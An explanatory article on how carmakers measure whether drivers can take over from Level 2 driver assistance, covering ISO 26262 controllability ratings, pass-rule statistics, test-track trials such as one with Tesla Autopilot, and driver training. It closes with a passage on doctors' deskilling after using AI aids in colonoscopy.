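A Level 2 system steers the car and controls its speed, but the car can drift out of its lane or fail to brake for a stationary car without any warning or request to take over. The driver is supposed to notice and step in. Before selling such a system, a carmaker has to judge how many drivers would do so in time. Engineers use the term "controllability" for how likely the people involved are to avoid harm by reacting in time. One way to measure it is to recruit drivers who have never used the system, let them get used to it, and then make something go wrong.

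### How controllability affects the safety requirements

ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in cars' electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one for:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous
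- controllability, from C0 to C3.

C0 means "controllable in general", C1 "simply controllable", C2 "normally controllable" and C3 "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Engineers commonly take C1 to mean that at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, and C2 at least 90%.

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Level D brings the strictest requirements for developing and testing the hardware and software. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The standard has a lookup table for this, but as long as no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same answer:

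| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | QM |

A potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving (S3 and E4) is at level D if drivers cannot control it, level C if they normally can, and level B if they easily can.

In a hazard analysis of lane-centring systems for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, analysts rated Level 2 systems twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, because of reports that drivers were misusing these systems despite the warnings in the owner's manual. If the system steers too little to stay in the lane or shuts off unexpectedly, the hazard is at level B with an engaged driver and level D with a disengaged one. If it steers too much, the hazard is at level D either way, presumably because even an attentive driver has little time to correct it.

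A carmaker that assumes the driver is attentive can thus build the same function to a lower standard, much as Boeing gave MCAS a lower hazard class because it trusted pilots to handle a failure.

A comparison of six safety standards, also for NHTSA, criticises this use of controllability. In its example, a car leaves a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on, and the radar may stop detecting the car ahead. A collision could be fatal (S3), but the situation is uncommon (E2) and the standard's examples rate the loss of an assistance system C0 or C1, so the hazard needs only ordinary quality management. The reviewers found it unclear what evidence supported that controllability rating. The final level might still be higher, because engineers must use the worst result from all the driving situations they consider. Where valid data are lacking, the reviewers consider using severity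 alone the most conservative approach.

They also point out that drivers' reactions depend on the displays and warnings, but engineers assign the safety levels early, usually before those details exist. A trial with drivers therefore tends to happen when the design already depends on its result.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers only malfunctions, not the system's normal performance. The current edition of its part on hazard ratings dates from 2018, and ISO has listed it for revision. If a Level 2 system was never able to brake for a stationary car, hitting one is not a malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limits, but carmakers can use the same kinds of driver trials for both standards.

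### From a code of practice to a list of questions

European carmakers and their partners began work on a common approach in 1998, when technical limits and worries about liability were delaying the introduction of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The first of three projects called RESPONSE proposed a code of practice, the second worked out what it should contain, and the third delivered it in October 2006. The European carmakers' association (ACEA) released a revised version, the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009).

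Under the code, a manufacturer can obtain its final proof of controllability from a panel of experts, a test with "naive subjects", or a direct recommendation by the development team. Naive subjects are ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system, so a test with them is a form of the untrained condition.

An expert panel is easier to arrange, but the code sets no measurable requirements for one. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared experts with naive participants in a simulator and reported no advantage for the experts they studied.

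The code has a pass rule for tests with drivers. If all 20 people in a representative sample can control the situation, then 85% of drivers can, as Wiggerich summarises it in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. Engineers often state this as 20 successes in 20 valid trials. The manufacturer should set success criteria that suit the system and the situation.

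A later European project, L3Pilot, extended this work to Levels 3 and 4. At Level 4, the driver has to take over only when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) lists 155 main questions for developers. Developers may answer "no" to some of them but should document the reasons for their decisions. The older code still covers Level 2.

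The new questions cover drivers in more detail. Developers should consider whether a test sample reflects customers' ages, backgrounds and previous experience, and whether an elderly or unwell driver could cope with a failure. They should also consider how drivers adapt to the system's limits over time and, after sales begin, whether owners are losing driving skill or misusing the system. But developers may still sign off controllability using expert assessments instead of a trial with customers.

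### What twenty successes prove

The 85% in the pass rule comes from a short calculation. If a share p of all drivers would succeed, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is p^n. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all 20 drivers in a trial control the situation, the manufacturer can be fairly confident that at least 86% of drivers could do so, because a lower true rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time (0.05^(1/20) = 0.861). Up to 14% of drivers might still fail.

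Turning the formula round gives the number of successes needed, without a single failure, to show a higher rate:

| Success rate to be shown | Successes needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A perfect result from 20 drivers therefore falls short of the 90% that engineers associate with C2, and far short of the 99% for C1. Few carmakers could run 299 surprise trials on a test track, each with a new driver.

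The rule is better at detecting a bad system than at confirming a good one. If 28% of drivers would crash, the chance that 20 drivers all succeed is about 0.1%. But a system that 95% of drivers can control has only a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20), and one that 99% can control has an 82% chance. Allowing one failure in a larger sample would be reasonable, since 29 successes out of 30 also support the claim that 85% of drivers can control the system.

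Repeated testing weakens the rule. Suppose that 90% of drivers can control a situation. The chance of passing any one test of 20 drivers is 12%, but the chance of passing at least one of five is about 48%. A manufacturer that changes a warning sound after each failed test and then tests 20 new drivers may eventually pass by luck. It should therefore report the failed tests too. It should also define a valid trial in advance, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a driver who crashed had not been using the system properly.

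The importance of a failure rate of up to 14% depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million cars each encounter it once every ten years, or 100,000 times a year in total. At a 14% failure rate there would be 14,000 crashes a year, and at 1% there would be 1,000. A trial in which all 20 drivers succeed is compatible with either rate. If the situation arises only from an electronic fault that affects ten cars a year, even a 14% failure rate would mean only one or two crashes a year.

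When a failure would be severe, making the fault rare is safer than depending on the driver to handle it. But the rarer the fault is, the less likely drivers are to have encountered it before, so the trial has to measure how they respond the first time.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply similar reasoning to driverless cars, which have to bring themselves to a safe stop when something fails. They argue that a success rate alone is not statistically defensible. They propose basing the class on the lower confidence bound and requiring the manufacturer to state the sample size, the conditions and what counts as a failure. Carmakers could report trials with human drivers in the same way. Instead of "controllable", they might write "controllable by at least 86% of drivers new to the system, at 60 km/h on an empty track,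 after 30 minutes' use".

### Autopilot on a German test track

Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, applied the RESPONSE rule to a Level 2 system already on sale. The 2023 paper reports a trial with 39 drivers aged 19 to 68, none of whom had practical experience with driver assistance. Twenty of them, chosen at random, used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3, and the other 19 drove the same car manually.

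The drivers believed they were assessing the car's use and comfort. The Autopilot group read part of the owner's manual, which told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene immediately if the system reached a limit. An experimenter sat beside them. They then followed another car around a 1.6 km track at up to 60 km/h for 14 laps, or about half an hour.

While they drove, a third experimenter took a crash target out of a tent beside the track and placed it in their lane. The professional driver in front steered around it about 15 metres, or one second, before reaching it. The Tesla could warn the participant and begin emergency braking, but it could not avoid the target unless the participant braked or steered. Because the track curved, the target was in view for at least 10 seconds before the car would hit it.

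Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Wiggerich recorded the lowest value for each driver, and the experimenter in the car rated each reaction on an 11-point scale on which higher scores were more dangerous. To pass, a group had to meet all three criteria:

| Criterion | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collides | Failed: 3 collided | Passed |
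| Average lowest time to collision is above 1 second | Passed: 1.26 s | Passed: 3.79 s |
| Nobody's reaction scores 7 or more | Failed: 4 did | Passed |

Autopilot therefore failed the test. It passed the second criterion only because one driver's lowest time to collision was 6.3 seconds. Without that driver, the average would have been (20 × 1.26 − 6.3) / 19, or about 0.99 seconds. Half of the Autopilot group came within a second of the target, while no manual driver did. Wiggerich suggests replacing the average with a measure such as the median.

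The result depends considerably on the criterion. The same 20 drivers have a success rate of 85% if success means avoiding a collision, and about 50% if it means staying at least a second away from one.

Wiggerich argues that the test is valid because all the manual drivers coped, which means that the situation was controllable and that the Autopilot group's difficulties came from using the system. The experimenter's ratings also agreed fairly well with those of a second person who watched the videos, and with the measured times to collision.

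The evidence for a difference in collisions is weak. Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.23. The difference in time to collision is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of that difference may come from following distance. The experimenters had set Autopilot to its closest distance, and nobody changed it. Manual drivers chose their own gap and could widen it when they saw the target, and some changed lanes before the car in front did. With Autopilot on, a driver had to press a button several times to increase the distance, or brake and switch the system off. Repeating the test with the same gap for both groups would show how much of the problem was inattention.

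Every driver had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but most of the Autopilot drivers waited for the car to deal with the target or warn them.

### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Swedish researchers had already found the same behaviour in a larger sample. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable assisted driving, the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

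The car's reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, not just see the hazard. In the sequence of noticing, diagnosing, choosing and acting, these drivers completed only the first step because they expected the car to brake.

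In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined whether having hands on the wheel matters and, according to Wiggerich, found similar problems. A camera or steering sensor can check where a driver's eyes and hands are, but no car on sale when Wiggerich wrote could detect whether the driver understood the situation.

Some warning signs may appear earlier. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) uses data from the complete drives of 54 of the Swedish participants to predict who would crash, and links crashing to their behaviour before the hazard appeared. A test that recorded only the last few seconds would miss this behaviour. If the link holds for other drivers, a car could respond to these signs during an ordinary trip.

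The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* measured when drivers first looked at a hazard separately from when they responded to it. With the system on, drivers began to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision than when they drove themselves. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspect was due to chance. In manual driving, most participants acted before a hazard became urgent.

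In later Swedish trials, nobody crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. Drivers learned from the request that they had to act, which they had previously failed to work out for themselves. A Level 2 system cannot be relied on to issue such a request, because it may not detect the problem.

### Simulating a future system in real traffic

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a method that BMW developed to test systems on public roads before they are built. A test track has no other traffic, and a finished car is difficult to change. In this method, a production car provides the steering and speed control, while reprogrammed displays make it look like the future system. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat has a second set of pedals and can grab the steering wheel. The safety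 driver also uses switches beside the seat to control when the system is available, issue warnings and trigger faults.

The researchers used this car in Phoenix, Arizona, to study a hands-free Level 2 system. They recruited eight people who used Level 2 systems several times a month and 12 who had never used one. Each drove three sections of about ten minutes with the system on. In the first section, the car drifted towards the hard shoulder and gave an urgent warning. In the third, it drifted without a warning.

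Video was available for 18 of the 20 participants. These 18 began to respond between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the drift started, and significantly sooner with the warning than without it. The drift with the warning always came first, when surprise should have been greatest, so the warning's benefit may be larger than the measured difference. Reaction times did not differ significantly between new and regular users.

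Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such drifts. With 18 successes out of 18, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/18), or about 85%. But some drivers steered back so sharply that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car, and several had already crossed the lane marking with one wheel. If either had counted as a failure, there would have been fewer than 18 successes. Crossing the line was harmless here because the car always drifted towards an empty shoulder, but it could be dangerous beside a lorry.

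The safety driver also triggered the drift only when the participant was attentive and traffic was light. This was necessary for safety, and it gives a clean measure of how fast an attentive driver reacts. But it leaves out the distracted drivers whom NHTSA's analysts rated separately, so the result would support a claim only about attentive drivers.

These drivers did much better than those on the Swedish and German tracks, probably because the task was different. Drivers can see and feel at once that a car is leaving its lane, but when a car that normally brakes by itself approaches an obstacle, everything seems normal until it is almost too late. A carmaker that tested only steering faults could therefore wrongly conclude that its drivers were also ready to intervene when automatic braking failed.

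### Whether new users are the worst case

Testing with new users seems cautious because they know the least about the system. In interviews after the Phoenix drives, seven of the 11 new users thought the system was responsible for the driving, compared with one of the seven regular users. If experience made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Witt and colleagues think experience may correct this belief.

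The mistaken beliefs did not show in how people drove. Even those who thought the system was responsible watched the road and grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted. But they had used the system for less than half an hour, and might have started to act on their beliefs if they had used it for a few weeks.

Experience can also make drivers worse supervisors, because each uneventful trip gives them another reason to trust the car. In the Swedish experiments, half an hour of reliable driving led many people to trust the car too much. Those participants were no longer complete beginners when the hazard appeared, so the length of the drive before a simulated failure can matter as much as whether the driver has used the system before. A trial that produced the failure in the first minute would test confusion about the controls but would probably miss this excessive trust.

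Owners come to trust and use these systems. In a survey reported in FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), users of adaptive cruise control gave it an average trust score of 3.76, apparently out of 5, and 69% said they used it frequently or all the time. Satisfaction with a system was linked to trust in it, and trust was linked to use. These results don't show that users trust the system too much, because their trust is warranted most of the time. But people who dislike a system tend to switch it off, so the remaining users are likely to be more trusting than a random sample of drivers.

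Some researchers now deliberately recruit experienced users. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), an experiment on failures that the car does not announce, used 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 (mean 27.5) who owned a car with driving automation or said they were familiar with it. The researchers chose them because such drivers are more likely to be early adopters of Level 2 systems. They are a reasonable sample of the first customers, but not of older drivers who buy the same car second-hand years later.

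The Phoenix study is the only one of these trials that compares new and regular users directly, and it is too small to be conclusive. All seven regular users coped, which puts the lower bound on the share of regular users who would cope at only 65%. For the 11 new users, the lower bound is 76%. Even if all 20 drivers in a mixed group coped, there could still be a serious problem among either new or regular users. To apply the RESPONSE rule to both, a carmaker would need 20 new users and 20 regular users.

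Experienced users are hard to find before a system goes on sale. A carmaker could lend cars to some drivers for several months, or invite early customers to a test track after half a year, using a cover story like the one in Germany. Comparing them with newcomers who face the same hazard on the same day would show whether the trust drivers build over months leads to more crashes than the trust they build in half an hour.

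## What drivers remember of instruction about driver assistance

The owner's manual for a Level 2 car lists situations that the system cannot handle. A driver may meet one of them years after reading the manual, or without ever having opened it. Sellers could fill some of the gap, but they rarely discuss a system's limits, as Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They surveyed 3,466 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that North American motor clubs support. Many of the questions concerned adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Buyers whose car had it recalled the following:

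| What the seller did | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the system | 66% | 52% |
| Explained how to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% |
| Explained when it might not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

Some of these conversations had happened up to five years earlier, so sellers may have explained more than buyers remembered. Renters hear even less. Only 19% of those whose car had the system recalled anyone mentioning it, but 78% used it.

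Mason and colleagues also tested what buyers knew. New-car buyers answered 64.7% of the questions on adaptive cruise control correctly and used-car buyers 65.1%, although sellers had told the new-car buyers more. With over 1,000 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of two percentage points. Either the sellers' explanations had little lasting effect or the used-car buyers had caught up in other ways, such as by driving with the system. Because the survey tested people only once, it cannot show which explanation is right.

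### How researchers measure understanding

A University of Iowa questionnaire tests drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control, meaning their understanding of how it works. It has 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes in which drivers predict what the car will do. Eight of the 23 items cover the system's function, for example that it does not steer, and the other 15 cover its limits, for example that it may miss a stopped car. Drivers also rate their confidence in each true-or-false answer.

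Someone who guessed at every statement and left the scenes blank would score about 10 out of 23, or 43%, so a score of 65% reflects less knowledge than it seems to.

Researchers can also put drivers in a simulator, create a situation beyond the system's limits and time how soon they brake or steer. The results may differ from those of the questionnaire. A questionnaire statement such as "the system may not detect motorcycles" reminds drivers of a limit they would have to remember unprompted on the road. Drivers who know the limit may also wait too long for the car to react, as did the Swedish drivers who hit an object they were looking at. Drivers who have never heard of the limit may still brake in time out of caution.

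Understanding does seem to affect behaviour, though. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust in it had no effect.

### Limits that drivers never meet

Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how drivers' first ideas about a system change once they use it. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. The researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out problems that the drivers would encounter, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then used the same system on the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within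 six weeks.

| Description | Change in understanding | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Served as the benchmark | Grew steadily |
| Real problems left out | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| False problems added | Moved towards the correct group's as the false problems faded | Started lower, then grew steadily |

Experience therefore corrected both kinds of error. The drivers who had read the idealised description learned of the system's problems through unpleasant surprises, which is probably why their trust fell. The correctly informed drivers met the same problems without losing trust.

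The researchers also gauged whether drivers expected trouble by giving them a visual task to work on throughout each drive. Drivers who saw a risky situation coming would be likely to do less of it. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when the system might reach a limit. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Those who had read about false problems were already less watchful by the second drive.

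Those drivers lost nothing by forgetting the warnings, because the problems did not exist. But a driver cannot tell a nonexistent problem from one that has not happened yet, so if uneventful driving makes drivers forget false warnings, it may make them forget true ones too.

A second study, on real roads, supports this. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues recruited 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They read about the system and its limits in the owner's manual, then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget genuine limits that they did not encounter.

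In other respects they learned quickly. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, under which each repetition adds less than the one before. In its simplest form,

difficulty on drive n = difficulty on drive 1 × n^(−b).

With an invented value of b = 0.5, difficulty halves by the fourth drive but does not halve again until the sixteenth. In the study, learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. A tester who looked only at how smoothly drivers operated the system would have missed that they were forgetting its limits.

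These findings differ from ordinary skill decay because the drivers kept using the system. They may have forgotten its limits over time, or concluded from trouble-free driving that the warnings did not matter. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that read the manual, did not drive with the system and took the questionnaire two months later. The difference matters because a reminder should help drivers who have forgotten the warnings, but those who have stopped believing them may need to see the system fail.

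Ordinary driving gives owners few chances to learn the system's limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner drives 500 km a month with the system on and encounters a particular limit on average once every 10,000 km. The chance that the owner won't encounter it in the first six months is e^(−3,000/10,000), or about 74%.

Beggiato's dissertation recommends that cars use their displays to remind drivers periodically of the system's limits. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) later studied text reminders about the driver's responsibility, together with more meaningful system names. A reminder about responsibility is easier to write than one about limits, but it does not tell the driver where the system is likely to fail.

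Researchers can also expose drivers to the rare limits early. In an experiment that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) summarises, drivers came to four simulator sessions about a week apart, with five events in each. One group met only routine limits, while the other also met rare ones. The foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* reports that the first group needed all four sessions to reach the understanding that the second had after one. The researchers measured knowledge straight after each session, so the result shows how fast drivers learned, but not how long they would remember a rare event.

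### New owners over six months

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people learning in their own cars. They recruited 39 drivers aged 25 to 65 who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. The drivers took the Iowa questionnaire six times over about six months and reported each week how far they had driven with the system. Average scores for the 37 who finished were as follows:

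| Week | What the system does | Its limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

Owners knew from the start what the system did. Their scores on questions about its limits rose by 8.4 percentage points, little more than one extra correct answer out of 15, and chance could plausibly explain the change (p = 0.07). Most of the gain came in the first month. Their confidence rose much more clearly.

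The study may have missed some early learning, because owners could have had the car for up to six weeks before the first questionnaire. In the on-road study, learning levelled off within three and a half hours of driving. But answering the same questions six times and reporting puzzling behaviour every week may have prompted these owners to look things up, so other owners might learn less.

Carney and colleagues then sorted the drivers by their final scores and confidence. The largest of the four groups, with 12 people, averaged 67% on the questionnaire and 90% on confidence. Over the six months, their scores had fallen by 3.6 points while their confidence had risen by 18.5. Another seven people averaged 52% at the end, about 11 points lower than at the start. These declines are probably exaggerated, because anyone who happened to do badly on the last questionnaire was more likely to land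 in a low-scoring group. Even so, mediocre knowledge combined with high confidence is worrying, because a driver who feels sure has little reason to check the manual.

The averages in the 2026 survey hide the same problem. New-car buyers' average confidence was 65.3%, almost equal to their average score. But when Mason and colleagues divided each person's confidence by their score, the ratios averaged 1.09 with a standard deviation of 0.54, so many individuals were much too confident or not confident enough.

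#### The owners in a simulator

After six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which adaptive cruise control failed to respond to three hazards. In one, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle, and the system accelerated towards 70 mph. In another, the car ahead drifted to the edge of the lane, and in the third it moved over, revealing a work zone.

Owners with higher questionnaire scores did not respond significantly sooner to any of the hazards. But with 27 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant. The figures for the motorcycle imply a correlation of about 0.3, so the study could easily have missed a real link. The correlation was close to zero for the other two hazards.

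Carney and colleagues also compared the owners with two groups from an earlier study. The strong group had received extensive training and understood the system well, while the weak group had received almost no training and understood it poorly. The owners' scores fell between the two. The strong group responded sooner than the owners to the motorcycle, but not significantly sooner to the other hazards. The owners did better than the weak group only when the car ahead drifted.

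When Carney and colleagues pooled all three groups, drivers with higher questionnaire scores tended to respond faster. This is weaker evidence for the questionnaire than it appears. If training improves both scores and response times, pooling trained and untrained drivers will produce a correlation even if the two are unrelated among drivers with the same training.

Carney and colleagues conclude that half a year of ownership does not match a short but extensive introduction. They may be right, but the earlier researchers formed their groups by screening people as well as training them, so the strong group may have started with an advantage. A fair comparison would also test owners and trained drivers the same length of time after they first learned about the system. The owners relied on what they still remembered after six months, and trained drivers might lose some of their advantage over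 the same period.

Nobody tested the owners' driving at the start, so the study cannot show whether their reactions improved or became worse over those months.

### Manuals, videos and practice

The best evidence on what happens over several weeks comes from Beggiato and his colleagues, who studied written instruction. Studies that compare written instruction with other methods mostly measure performance soon after the lesson. *Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, for example, reports that people performed better in a simulator after video training than after text. A manufacturer would need a later test to know whether the advantage lasts.

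The most detailed comparison is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025), by Zhang, Kim and Brennan. In one experiment, 60 people received basic training on the systems and their limits. Some then got question-and-answer feedback, and others got extra material on distraction and misplaced trust. In the other experiment, 60 different people learned by watching a video, watching a demonstration inside a car, or taking part inside a car.

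All the methods increased knowledge. Feedback produced the largest gains, and training in a car produced larger gains than video. Taking part helped slightly more than watching in video training, but made no difference in the car.

In the simulator, however, no method led to significantly better decisions about switching the system off when it could not work reliably. Some methods led to faster reactions or steadier steering in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern. A carmaker that judged its training by a questionnaire would prefer lessons in a car, even though the driving results give little reason to prefer any method.

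The driving results do not show that training is useless, because everyone received at least the basic lesson, leaving no untrained group for comparison. The second experiment split 60 people into four groups, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. The published summary does not mention a delay between training and test, so the results are best treated as a measure of immediate learning, which Soderstrom and Bjork found is often a poor guide to what lasts.

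Training can also focus on the driver's role. DeGuzman (2023), in a University of Toronto thesis, compared videos about a system's limits with videos about the driver's responsibility. An online study found few differences between them. In interviews, though, some people without experience of driver assistance seemed less interested in using it after learning about its limits. Similarly, Beggiato and Krems's over-warned group had lower trust at first. Their trust recovered once they used the system, but people who never switch it on will not have that chance.

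*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) reports a clearer result from a simulator experiment in which the car monitored drivers' attention. Compared with no training, training on the driver's responsibility improved behaviour, but training on the automation's limits did not. Drivers benefited further in events that the training had covered, which suggests that they may not apply a lesson widely.

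One possible explanation is that "you must act" is a single rule that applies everywhere, whereas a list of limits helps only if the driver recalls the right item in time. The single rule might also be easier to remember for months, but the study's abstract reports no later retest.

Beggiato and Krems's experiment comes closer to a delayed test, but its participants used the system between measurements. A manufacturer that retested trained owners after a delay would have to record how much they had driven and which of the system's limits they had encountered, because experience might strengthen their memory of some parts of the lesson and weaken their memory of others.

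### Legal duties to instruct drivers

Most official efforts to educate drivers are recommendations. According to Wang and colleagues, who tested takeover training in Guangzhou, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends adding automation to driver education, including its limits and the risk of relying on it too much. Britain's Department for Transport has mentioned in-car training modules and point-of-sale demonstrations for automated lane keeping. Wang and colleagues know of no widely agreed standard for training users. Driving schools could also teach the subject, but Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025) note in *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies* that researchers have not studied structured courses extensively.

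China is going further with a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2 systems. The government announced the standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026), it includes requirements for instruction manuals and user training. So far in 2026, 70% of new passenger cars sold in China have had such a system.

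*Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system*, a September 2025 draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, shows how the law could require driver training. For navigation-assisted systems, the most advanced of the three types the draft covers, the car would have to identify whether the driver has completed training. It could activate the system only after confirming that the driver has read and understood the instructions. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists user notification among the areas where the draft differs from international rules.

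Li's report on the final standard does not mention this lock, so the final requirement may be different. An April 2026 version of the standard gave newly approved models 13 months after its effective date to comply and existing models 25 months, according to *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, an article from the car-industry news service Gasgoo. If the final standard kept those periods, the deadlines would be February 2028 and February 2029.

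Locking driver assistance until each driver confirms that they understand it would reach people who miss the dealer's explanation, including borrowers and second-hand buyers. The lock's value depends on how the car checks understanding. Drivers can tick a box without reading anything, and a short quiz would mainly measure what they had read a minute earlier, so neither would show what they remember a year later.

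The 2025 draft also requires a visual message after each start of the car, at the latest when the driver first activates the system. The message reminds the driver to keep carrying out the driving task. It appears more often than the periodic reminders Beggiato recommended, but it concerns the driver's role, not the system's limits. Drivers may also stop noticing a message that appears on every trip.

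If a car records who completed the training, the manufacturer could use that record to test what drivers remember as well as to unlock the system. With drivers' consent, it could ask randomly chosen owners a few of the original questions while the car is parked, once per owner, after three, six or twelve months. The answers would show which limits owners forget first, though not how they react on the road, and the manufacturer could use them to decide which reminders to display.

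## Doctors working without an AI aid after months of using it

Some automation only points things out, and the operator still does the task. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps (growths on the bowel wall), especially adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

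A hospital that installs this aid still needs doctors who can work without it. The computer scientist Catherine Menon says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a cyberattack or IT failure could suddenly make the aid unavailable.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, compared doctors' unaided work before and after their centres introduced such an aid. Their main measure was

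adenoma detection rate = examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all examinations.

They also counted cancers as finds. Patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many of the doctor's patients have adenomas.

Four centres introduced the aid between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and the study covered about three months on either side, from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the aid turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the aid.

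| | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, no aid | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, aid off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, aid on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In unaided examinations, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), equivalent to finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six before, so the drop was probably mostly in less dangerous adenomas, though these counts are too small to be sure.

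The fall was also uneven. The published totals give these rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before | After, aid off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Most of the fall came from the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few doctors.

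### What else changed that winter

Detection fell after the aid arrived, but attributing the fall to the aid requires assuming that nothing else lowered detection. Around the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

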